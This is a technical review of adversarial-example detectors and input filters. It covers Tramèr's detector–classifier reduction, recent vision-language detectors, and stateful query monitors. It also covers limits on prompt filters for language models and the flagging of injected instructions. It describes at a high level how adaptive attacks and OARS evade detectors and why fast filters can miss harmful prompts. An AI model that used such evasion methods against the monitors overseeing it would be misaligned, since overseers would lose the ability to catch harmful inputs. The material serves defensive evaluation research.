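Here d is the distance between two images, such as the L2 or L-infinity norm of their difference. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust error. Both definitions cover the worst image an attacker could choose. A system can't score well by rejecting everything, because rejecting a natural image counts as a failure.

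### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose that g has robust error β at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem states that we can then build an ordinary classifier f with a robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. Given an image x′, f works as follows:

1. Run g on x′. If g gives a label, use that label.
2. If g rejects x′, search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that g accepts, and use its label.
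3. If g rejects all of those too, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker changes any natural image x on which g does not fail into x′, moving it by at most ε/2. If g accepts x′, the label it gives is correct, because x′ is within ε of x and g gives no wrong labels within that distance.

If g rejects x′, the search always finds an accepted image, because g accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different accepted image, z, first. Since x and z are each within ε/2 of x′, they are within ε of each other. Since g gives no wrong labels within ε of x, it labels z correctly.

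So f succeeds on every natural image where g does, which means its robust error is no higher than g's. It is also at least as accurate as g on unaltered images, because it copies every label g gives.

A made-up one-pixel image shows where the factor of two comes from. The pixel's natural value is 100 and ε is 8. The system g labels values from 97 to 103 correctly, rejects the other values from 92 to 108, and mislabels 109. An attacker who can move the pixel by 4 changes it to 104, which g rejects. The classifier then searches within 4 of that value, from 100 to 108. In that range, g accepts only 100 to 103 and labels them all correctly. If the attacker could move the pixel by 5, to 105, the search would run from 101 to 109 and might return the wrong label at 109.

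Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because only 000 and 111 are valid. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing whichever valid string is closer to the one received.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier f with robust error β at distance ε/2, we can build a system g with robust error at most β at distance ε. g runs f on the input and on every image within ε/2 of it. If all the labels agree, g outputs that label, and otherwise it rejects the input.

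Suppose that f does not fail on x, and an attacker moves x by up to ε to reach x′. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, which is close enough to x for f to label it correctly. If g accepts x′, then f assigns the same label to every image within ε/2 of x′. This includes the halfway image, so the label is correct.

In this direction, g's accuracy on natural images falls to the robust accuracy of f, because g rejects any natural image that lies too close to another class. For example, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench labels 93.68% of natural images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The system built from it would have the same robust accuracy at 16/255, but would reject or mislabel about 26% of natural images.

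Being allowed to reject therefore does help, since the system can cope with perturbations twice as large. But it does not make the problem fundamentally easier unless computing time matters. Limits on classifiers carry over too. Tramèr mentions a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that, for some tasks, any classifier that is accurate on natural inputs must have a high robust error. If that limit holds for classifiers at distance ε, the theorem extends it to detectors at 2ε. (The paper gives the second distance as ε/2, which appears to be a slip.)

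### What published detectors would imply

Suppose researchers report 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for a system that can reject images. Their result implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr wrote, the best known figure for a classifier trained without extra data was about 79%, so most experts would have doubted a claim of 90%, and the claim about the detector deserves the same doubt.

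Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 rather than 4/255, so it gives only a range for this example. The best model's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between 73.71%, its accuracy at 8/255, and 93.68%, its accuracy on natural images. The midpoint is about 84%, so a claim of 90% would probably still be a record, though a less surprising one.

A detection claim at 16/255 can be compared directly with the leaderboard. At that limit, RADAR let through about 1% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 5%. The ordinary undefended model on RobustBench mislabels another 5% of natural photographs. If RADAR's classifier was similar, its robust accuracy would be about 100 − 1 − 5 − 5 = 89%. By the reduction, this implies a classifier 15 percentage points better than the best on the leaderboard at 8/255. Replacing the 1% with 17%, the highest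 success rate for attacks with smaller changes, lowers the estimate to 73%, about level with the leaderboard's best model. This supports the suspicion that RADAR's tests at the larger limit missed many successful attacks.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Some papers reported robust error directly. For the others, he added the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error, and subtracted the total from 100%. This sum can count the same image twice, so his figures may understate the results the papers implied. He then compared each figure with the best classifier he knew of at half the distance. The table shows seven of the 14 detectors, with all limits given for pixel values from 0 to 1.

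| Detector | Dataset | Limit | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma) | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Added noise (Roth) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
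| Feature squeezing (Xu) | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Late principal components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet | L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, though none of the papers reported such an advance. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies a robust accuracy of 76% at 5/255, which would still be a record. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison that includes 30 robust ImageNet classifiers, the highest robust accuracy is 64% at 4/255, where attacks are weaker.

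One of the 12 claims can be dismissed without running an attack. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST with changes of up to 8.9 in the L2 norm, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often turn a 3 into a genuine 8, which a detector would have no basis for flagging. The reported robust accuracy of at least 74% must therefore come from an attack that missed easy solutions.

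Tramèr chose the 14 partly because their results were easy to convert, so 12 in 14 is not an estimate for detectors in general. He also treated results against particular attacks as if they held for all attacks, which is a little unfair to researchers such as Xu and colleagues, who had assumed an attacker unaware of the detector. Their measurements could be accurate and still provide almost no information about the worst case.

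Passing this check is also not evidence that a detector works, although failing it is a reason to look for a better attack. The noise detector by Roth and colleagues passed, because 66% is below 79%, yet an adaptive attack evaded it completely.

The theorem fits certified defences well. These defences are mathematically proven to withstand every perturbation within the limit, so testing them with a weak attack cannot inflate their scores. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% at 8/255. With the limits doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector thus nearly matched the classifier's accuracy at twice the perturbation limit, as the theorem predicts, although two systems are a small sample.

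### Could a fast detector still exist?

The constructed classifier has to search the images within ε/2 of its input for one the detector accepts. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to four steps in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A program doesn't have to try them all, but when the detector is a neural network, no known fast method is guaranteed to find an accepted image.

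The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, reliable detector, even if every equally robust classifier were too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that such a detector exists for ordinary photographs, because lack of data seems to hold robust classifiers back more than lack of computing power. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but they do not do as well on new ones. His construction needs no additional training data and uses extra computing power only when it classifies an image. If that extra computing power were enough to produce such a robust classifier, researchers would probably have found other slow but robust classifiers by now.

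This argument rests on experience rather than proof. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which robust classifiers exist but no fast learning method can find them. Tramèr acknowledges that his theorem doesn't extend these results to detectors, because it shows only that a detector would imply a slow classifier.

The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two short steps can't add up to a long one. Adversarial patches, which cover part of an image like a sticker, break this condition. Two copies of an image with patches in opposite corners each differ from the original by one patch, but no single patch turns one copy into the other. The theorem therefore does not cover patches. It also does not cover attacks that replace the whole image or make changes so large that the correct label changes.

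### Rejecting arbitrary inputs in batches

A defender can get a guarantee against arbitrary inputs by collecting many of them before deciding which to reject. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studied selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to label some inputs, and gave the classifier a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs.

They illustrate the value of rejection with points on a line, where the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. Suppose the training examples are "yes" at 4, 5 and 6 and "no" at 1 and 9. Everything from 4 to 6 must then be "yes", and everything below 1 or above 9 must be "no". A classifier that rejects inputs between 1 and 4 and between 6 and 9 never makes a mistake, whatever inputs an attacker chooses.

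For harder problems, the defender also needs the batch. An attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it thousands of times. Each copy may look normal on its own, but a thousand near-identical inputs in one batch are suspicious. The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, uses the batch like this:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Collect the test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of h and of the algorithm.
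3. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs still accepted.
4. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no such classifier remains.

The method assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers being searched. That rule agrees with h on the training examples, because h labels them all correctly. If h made many errors on the accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search in step 3 would not be over. So when the algorithm stops, h can make few errors on the inputs it accepts. The algorithm also rejects few natural inputs, because it never rejects a training example and natural inputs come from the same distribution.

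With n training examples and n test inputs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that both the share of test inputs that h accepts and mislabels and the share of natural inputs rejected are at most:

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here ε* is an error rate, not a distance, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. For intervals on a line, d = 2, so with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, both rates are at most about 7.6%. If d were a million, guaranteeing rates of at most 10% would take about 6.7 billion training examples and as many test inputs. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for them at realistic sample sizes.

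Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some types of classifier, the number of test inputs must grow in proportion to d/ε² for a target error rate ε, so a sharper analysis would not remove the need for a large batch. The guarantee therefore suits someone vetting an image collection better than a service that must answer each upload immediately. It also requires each input's correct label to stay the same between training and use.

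*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in practice, the method has not done well with deep networks under strong attacks. The paper returns to small perturbations and combines a test batch with the rejection rule from Tramèr's converse, using a search distance of ε/3. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this approach reached a robust accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result the paper cites. The best ordinary classifier on RobustBench has since reached 73.71% without using a batch or rejecting any inputs, although the two tests used different attacks.

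### A limit on filters for prompts

Filters for language models face a different kind of limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, considered a filter that reads each prompt first and should reject those that would make the model produce something harmful. They made three main assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
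- Its builders can try prompts on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve, with no shortcut. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist, but nobody has proved it.

Under these assumptions, for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the model has enough computing time to find meaning in a prompt that the filter does not have time to find.

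Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Their claim that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle is easy to read too broadly, because the theorem rules out only a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model. It gives no estimate of how many attacks a filter would stop with any existing model. It also does not affect a rule that removes invisible characters, because applying that rule does not require judging whether a prompt is harmful.

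The main theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would itself need to be made safe, and that its owner might as well use it instead of the model.

For some tasks, it may be easier to give a good answer to a malicious input than to detect it. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that these two defences are equivalent for classification. But they also constructed a generative task, where each input has many acceptable answers, in which a system can answer safely even though detection is impossible. This result also depends on cryptographic assumptions.

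The difference arises because each image in a classification task has only one correct label. If two classifiers disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement is a reason to flag the image. Two different summaries of the same document may both be good, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is bad.

In the revised version of that paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss examine how much computing power each side has. They proved that any classification task a computer can learn with modest resources has an attack that fools every much weaker defender, a defence that withstands every much weaker attacker, or both. "Much weaker" means having less than about the square root of the other side's resources, such as 1,000 units against a million. They also constructed a generative task on which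 a defender who does extra computing after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. Tramèr's theorem does not apply in their setting, because the inputs can be anything and both sides have limited computing power.

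## Do image detectors published since 2025 hold up better?

Image detectors published since 2025 hold up slightly better than older ones, at most. They catch most altered images when the attacker doesn't try to evade them, even images from attacks they weren't trained on. Adaptive attacks still get many images past them. In the most careful recent test, from November 2026, more than half of the images altered within the usual L-infinity limit evaded a detector that had been trained on adaptive attacks. Reported results are better for detectors that monitor a whole series of queries, but they come from small tests.

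### From fixed labels to open descriptions

The detectors of 2017 and 2018 protected classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Many newer ones protect vision-language models, which write free-form answers, so an attacker can aim for a false description instead of a wrong label. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites research in which such attacks succeeded almost every time against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the attackers had no access to either model's internals.

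Detectors can also get new evidence from vision-language models. Many of these detectors use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and an image's embedding is close to that of text describing it. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and so on, and picks the closest. A detector can reuse these comparisons, or use the position of an image's embedding relative to those of other images, without retraining CLIP.

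### Features that altered images activate

SAEgis, published in May 2026, uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a model's internal values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then tries to rebuild the values from them. The researchers trained several on 500,000 samples inside Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Each had 32,768 features, with 64 active at a time. The detector then works as follows:

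1. Run 800 clean images and 100 altered ones through the model and record which features they activate.
2. Keep the 256 features that respond most to altered images compared with clean ones.
3. For each new image, count how many of the 256 are active in each of the units into which the model divides the image, and average the counts.
4. Flag the image if its average exceeds a threshold that 98% of a separate set of clean images stay below.

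The best version of SAEgis averaged the counts from three layers of the model. The researchers tested it with three attacks on three collections: images from a 2017 competition, everyday photographs and medical images. Each test used 100 clean and 100 altered images. When the researchers chose the features using the same attack and collection as in the test, SAEgis caught 91% to 100% of the altered images. When they chose the features using an older attack, it caught 90% to 99% of the images altered by two newer ones. In the same test, a version that used only an early layer caught 83% to 98%, while one that used only a late layer caught 28% to 58%.

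False alarms were a bigger problem. The threshold was meant to flag about 2% of clean images, but it was set using only 100 images of one kind. When the features and threshold came from one collection and the test images from another, the reported precision and recall imply false positive rates of 1% to 22%, averaging about 8%. The highest rate came from a detector prepared on medical images and tested on the competition images. Resetting the threshold with clean images of the new kind would probably reduce false alarms, but also lower recall somewhat.

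A simpler method did about as well as SAEgis on both known and unseen attacks when it also combined layers. It compared the model's internal values directly with average values for clean and altered images. SAEgis was clearly better only when the kind of image changed, with an average precision of 93% against 71% for the simpler method.

The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about SAEgis. All three attacks are designed only to change how the model describes the image, so "firewall" in the title is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

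### An image's distance from its neighbours

In July 2026, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, applied several older distance measures to the embeddings of vision-language models. The simplest compares an image's embedding z with those of a random batch of clean images and averages the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest:

score(z) = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

The other measures are local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the Mahalanobis distance and kernel density.

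Clean embeddings in these models vary mostly along a few directions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that ordinary attacks push embeddings in directions where clean ones vary little. They also offer a proof that altered images should be further, on average, from random clean images than other clean images are. The proof assumes that clean embeddings lie within a distance α of some surface and that altered ones lie more than 3α from it.

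Those conditions alone do not guarantee the conclusion. If the surface is a long straight line, an altered image just off its middle is closer to most clean images than a natural image at its end is. In practice, an attacker who knows about the detector will also try to keep the altered image close to the surface, which breaks the assumption.

Results were often excellent against ordinary attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The nearest-neighbour score had a ROC-AUC of 0.997 on ImageNet photographs with one version of CLIP, and a threshold that caught 95% of altered images flagged 1.6% of clean ones. The score failed on ALBEF, a model that merges image and text into a joint representation, when the attack targeted that representation. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.52, and a threshold that caught 95% of altered images flagged 94% of clean ones.

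For the adaptive test, the researchers added the detector's score to the attacker's objective. The attacker knew everything except which clean images the detector would use for comparison. They ran the attack on four models and two collections of captioned photographs. The nearest-neighbour score had a ROC-AUC of 0.50 to 0.74, compared with 0.97 or more against most ordinary attacks on the same data. LID's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.32 to 0.95.

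Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that GeoDetect continues to "reliably distinguish" altered images from clean ones on all the models. On one of the collections, the nearest-neighbour score did no better than guessing for two of the four models, and in the worst case LID usually ranked altered images as less suspicious than clean ones.

The better LID results may also be misleading. In five of the 20 comparisons, LID detected the adaptive attack more easily than the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues consider this a sign of a poor attack, although the smaller comparison batches in some adaptive tests could explain part of the difference. LID is also difficult to attack using gradients, because a tiny change to an image can alter which clean images count as its neighbours.

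The test therefore meets the rule that the attacker must know about the detector, but not the rule that the attack must be strong. It used one fixed balance between fooling the model and evading the detector, and the results don't include false positive rates. The researchers report that GeoDetect also remained "robust" against a version of Bryniarski and colleagues' attack, but they use the same word for the results above.

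### Seventy descriptions of one image

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. A perturbation that makes CLIP misclassify a ship as a truck may also change how closely the image matches descriptions of plants or food.

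The detector, published in October 2026, reduces the 70 similarities to a profile of 43 numbers. Of these, 28 summarise the seven groups, for example by their average and highest similarity. Others measure whether related descriptions get similar scores. If s₁, …, s₇₀ are the similarities and A_ij is a weight that is above zero only when descriptions i and j are close in meaning, one of these numbers is:

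E = Σ A_ij (s_i − s_j)²

where the sum covers every pair once. Two related descriptions with a weight of 1 and scores of 0.25 and 0.24 add 0.0001 to the total. If the scores are 0.25 and 0.15, they add 0.01, a hundred times as much.

The profile also records how much the similarities change when the detector slightly shifts or blurs the image or adjusts its contrast. This resembles the idea behind feature squeezing, and it improved the results more than any other addition to the group summaries. A small network then turns the profile into a score. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 5%, the full detector caught 92.9% of images made with projected gradient descent, an attack it had trained on.

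The researchers tested three versions of CLIP on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet. They used five attacks, one of which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently. With a separate detector for each attack, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.91 to nearly 1. Detectors trained only on projected gradient descent scored from 0.90 to nearly 1 on the other four attacks.

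Some of those tests were easy, though. On Tiny ImageNet, CLIP's confidence in its own answer was a better detector than the profile in six of 15 cases. The profile's advantage was clearer on STL-10, where confidence did much worse. The profile also requires CLIP to process four versions of each image, so it takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with six for GeoDetect's nearest-neighbour score.

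Against adaptive versions of three attacks, the detector's average ROC-AUC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, while four distance-based detectors averaged 0.65 to 0.75. Vashagh and Razavi-Far write that the attack included the detector in its search, but they say little about how. They don't report the number of steps, the balance between fooling CLIP and evading the detector, or the share of images that fooled CLIP. The test therefore does not meet the accepted rules, and a reader cannot tell whether the attack was strong.

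### A second model that checks the label

A month later, the same two researchers published a much better test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it as a verifier. For each image, the classifier picks a label, and the verifier calculates how probable that label is. The suspicion score is:

A(x) = 1 − v(ŷ | x)

where ŷ is the classifier's label and v(ŷ | x) is the verifier's probability for it. If the classifier labels a picture "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85. Each label has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images with that label exceed it.

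The verifier learns to recover the correct labels of images that the training attack has adjusted to mislead both models. The attack also pushes the classifier's internal values toward an "activation signature", a pattern of up to 256 values typical of the class that the image imitates. The system does not need the signatures after training.

The signatures that give the method its name made detection worse. On CIFAR-10, 57% of adaptive attacks evaded the full detector, compared with 51% for a version trained without signatures. The signatures did help the verifier label clean images more accurately. Nearly all of the detector's resistance to evasion came from training on adaptive attacks. In a separate comparison, leaving out that training raised the evasion rate from 54% to nearly 100%.

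All the main tests used adaptive attacks. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5.1% to 5.6%, three attacks evaded the detector 57% of the time on CIFAR-10, 56% to 57% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 51% on STL-10. Two of the three attacks were not used in training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught only 22% to 29% of the adversarial images.

An attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 evaded the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% of the time on STL-10. Image size probably explains the difference. In a 32×32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of only 1.7, so the L2 attack could make larger changes than any used in the verifier's training. In a 96×96 image, the same change gives a norm of 5.2, so 3.0 is well within the training range. This assumes that the verifier received the STL-10 images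 at full size, as its longer running time suggests.

By Carlini and Wagner's rules, this is the best adaptive test of the four detectors described so far. The researchers attacked every detector directly, checked that each image fooled the classifier and stayed within the limit, reported recall at two false positive rates, and released their code. They did not use Zimmermann and colleagues' test with a planted adversarial example, but that matters less because the attacks already succeed more than half the time and a stronger attack could only make the detector look worse.

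The result also passes Tramèr's check. It amounts to a robust accuracy of roughly 34% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which implies a classifier with 34% at 4/255, a plausible figure. The result is not impressive, though, because the best classifier on RobustBench does more than twice as well at 8/255 without rejecting any images. That classifier probably used far more computing power and data, but the comparison shows how little this detector gains from being allowed to reject images.

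The November test also suggests that the October attack was weak. In November, the attack reduced a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 to a ROC-AUC of 0.006, so the detector ranked almost every altered image as less suspicious than the clean ones. In October, a similar detector had scored 0.74 against an adaptive version of the same basic attack. The models were different, and the November detector used a simpler form of the distance, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

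### The results side by side

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole batch of images for unusual variation, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It flagged 82% of batches of ten images altered by an adaptive attacker, and every such batch of 30. When only ten of the 50 images in a batch were altered, it flagged 35% of batches, even though the attacker was not adaptive.

FeatureLens (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a small classifier that uses 51 measurements of the image, such as edge density, and needs no access to the model it protects. GraphRectify (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector when its owner replaces the classifier. A 100-step adaptive attack was worse at evading GraphRectify than a one-step attack, so the longer search may have failed or mainly optimized for fooling the classifier rather than the detector.

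The table gives each detector's range of results. An empty cell means the paper's headline results include no test of that kind. The measures differ, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Detector | Measure | Known attacks | Unseen attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAEgis, three layers | Recall | 91–100% | 90–99% | |
| GeoDetect, nearest neighbours | ROC-AUC | 0.33–1.00 | | 0.50–0.74 |
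| GeoDetect, LID | ROC-AUC | 0.74–1.00 | | 0.32–0.95 |
| Response profiles | ROC-AUC | 0.91–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Signature-guided verifier, L-infinity | Recall | | | 43–49% |
| Signature-guided verifier, L2 | Recall | | | 4–62% |
| USAD, batches of ten | Batches flagged | | 100% | 82% |
| FeatureLens | Accuracy | 97.8–99.8% | 86.2–99.6% | |
| GraphRectify | ROC-AUC | | | 0.84–0.91 |

The GeoDetect rows cover only the captioned photographs so that the ordinary and adaptive results use the same data. USAD trains only on clean images, so its training data includes none of the ordinary attacks.

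Good results on unseen attacks are a poor guide to how a detector will do against adaptive ones. Response profiles lost little performance when the attack changed but much more when the attacker took the detector into account. An unfamiliar attack may still leave the traces a detector looks for, because nobody designed it to hide them.

### Watching a sequence of queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can still submit an image, check the output, change the image slightly and try again. This often takes tens of thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. A detector that stores earlier queries can look for this pattern even if no single image seems suspicious.

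An early version from 2020 compared the queries from each account, so an attacker could avoid it by using several accounts. Blacklight, introduced in 2022, compares queries from all users. As Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe it, the method works like this:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that small changes often disappear.
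2. Divide the image into short runs of pixels and convert each run to a hash, a code that is the same whenever the rounded values are the same.
3. Keep a random selection of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries, and flag the image if enough hashes match.

Suppose each fingerprint has 50 hashes and the system flags an image with 25 matches (both numbers are invented). Two unrelated photographs might share one or two hashes, while two successive queries from an attack might share 40. Comparing hashes is fast, so the system can check each query against many earlier ones.

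Feng, Hooda and colleagues introduced OARS, an attack on query-history detectors, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). The attacker uses the detector's decisions to learn how different two queries must be to avoid a match, then adapts an existing attack to keep its queries that far apart. Feng and colleagues report that this raised success rates against then-recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

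A defender can respond by counting less similar images as matches, but this increases false alarms. Stills from a fixed camera, for example, share most of their background. Lee and colleagues found that Blacklight's default settings flagged 96% to 100% of harmless sequences of camera stills.

Their proposal, from June 2026, adds a second check. It first groups similar queries, using looser matching and secret random changes to the rounding that make the matching harder to predict. It then looks at the model's confidence in its first answer across each group. During an attack, that confidence tends to drift because each query builds on earlier results. A standard statistical test, the Ljung-Box test, measures whether nearby values in the sequence are related:

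Q = n(n + 2) × [ρ₁²/(n − 1) + ρ₂²/(n − 2) + … + ρₕ²/(n − h)]

Here n is the number of queries, and ρₖ is the correlation between confidence values k queries apart. If the order of the values carries no information, the correlations are near zero and Q is small. The system flags a group if its Q is larger than chance would likely produce.

Lee and colleagues tested the system against five attacks. In one test, it flagged all 100 attack sequences on each of two datasets and none of the 300 harmless sequences. This is encouraging because some of the harmless sequences were successive camera stills, in which a slowly moving object could also change confidence gradually. The system usually identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, long before the attack was likely to succeed.

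In a second test, the researchers mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 7,000 harmless images. They report an average true positive rate of 1.00 on both datasets, with false positive rates of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. Blacklight's default settings gave false positive rates of 0.31 and 0.42, respectively.

It is unclear what the false positive rate of 0.06 means, because the paper defines the term in two ways. If it is the share of harmless queries that were flagged, the system would raise about 420 false alarms for 50 attack queries, which would be a serious problem for a busy service. If it is the share of flagged queries that were harmless, the system would raise about three, which would hardly matter.

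The researchers also ran two OARS-enhanced attacks against the first check, using 20 images from each dataset. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. The researchers acknowledge that a successful attack is still possible, but expect it to need many more queries or a lot of visible noise. With only 20 images per dataset, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

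Their version of OARS may also have been weak. Against Blacklight, it succeeded on 35% or 55% of ImageNet images, depending on the basic attack, and on no CIFAR-10 images. Feng and colleagues reported far higher rates, so its failure against the new system is less convincing evidence that the system resists OARS. The OARS test also left out the confidence check, so it did not show whether an attacker could evade that check.

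Even a perfect query-history detector could miss an adversarial image prepared on a substitute model. If the image transfers to the target model, the attacker may need to submit it only once, which leaves no sequence of queries to detect.

### Can AI agents test defences?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Five years later, two of them helped create *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on this task. The agents receive the code of published defences against adversarial examples, along with simpler defences written as exercises.

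One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Another, based on a stronger model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. By early 2025, agents could carry out some adaptive evaluations without human help, but they failed on most research code. Agents in late 2026 would probably do better, because they have become much better at programming and research.

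When an agent defeats a defence, anyone can check the image it found. A failed attack, whether by an agent or a person, is much weaker evidence about the defence than a successful one.

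## When should a system block, strip or flag an input?

Whether to block, strip or flag an input depends mostly on how rare attacks are. When only one input in many thousands is harmful, almost every flag is a false alarm, even from a detector that does very well in tests. Blocking every flagged input would turn away many honest users for each attacker, and few services have the staff to review all the flags. Stripping hidden text is usually better because it does little harm to most legitimate inputs, although it can remove text that somebody needs.

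### From error rates to precision

Suppose that N inputs arrive and a share π of them, the base rate, is harmful. A detector with recall R flags πRN of the harmful inputs. If its false positive rate is F, it also flags (1 − π)FN of the harmless ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Odds make the same relation easier to use:

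true alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × (R / F)

A flag multiplies the odds that an input is harmful by the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate. For a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, that factor is 16. If one input in ten is harmful, the odds rise from 1:9 to 16:9, so precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, is 64%. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the odds rise from 1:999 to 16:999, and precision is 1.6%.

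The next table applies the formula to a detector with 100% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| Harmful inputs | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 34% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 |

At low base rates, a small difference in false positive rates matters more than a large difference in recall. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, one detector would have a precision of 57% and the other 13%, because the second detector's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

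*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) argues that a detector's recall and false positive rate carry over to a new pool of inputs, while its precision does not. The two rates carry over only if the new inputs are of the same kind. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested ProtectAI v2, a classifier for injected instructions. The classifier flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the harmless records and messages that an AI agent's tools returned in one benchmark. A defender therefore has to measure the false positive rate on its own traffic before using it to calculate precision.

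### Two cases

A rule that flagged every GitHub post with hidden text would have raised 4,902,477 flags in Nakibly and Babo's data for 43 known attacks, or one attack per 114,000 flags. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 81,700 hours, or 40 years of full-time work. Attacks made up one in 3.3 million of all the posts, so the rule does narrow the search, but only by a factor of 29.

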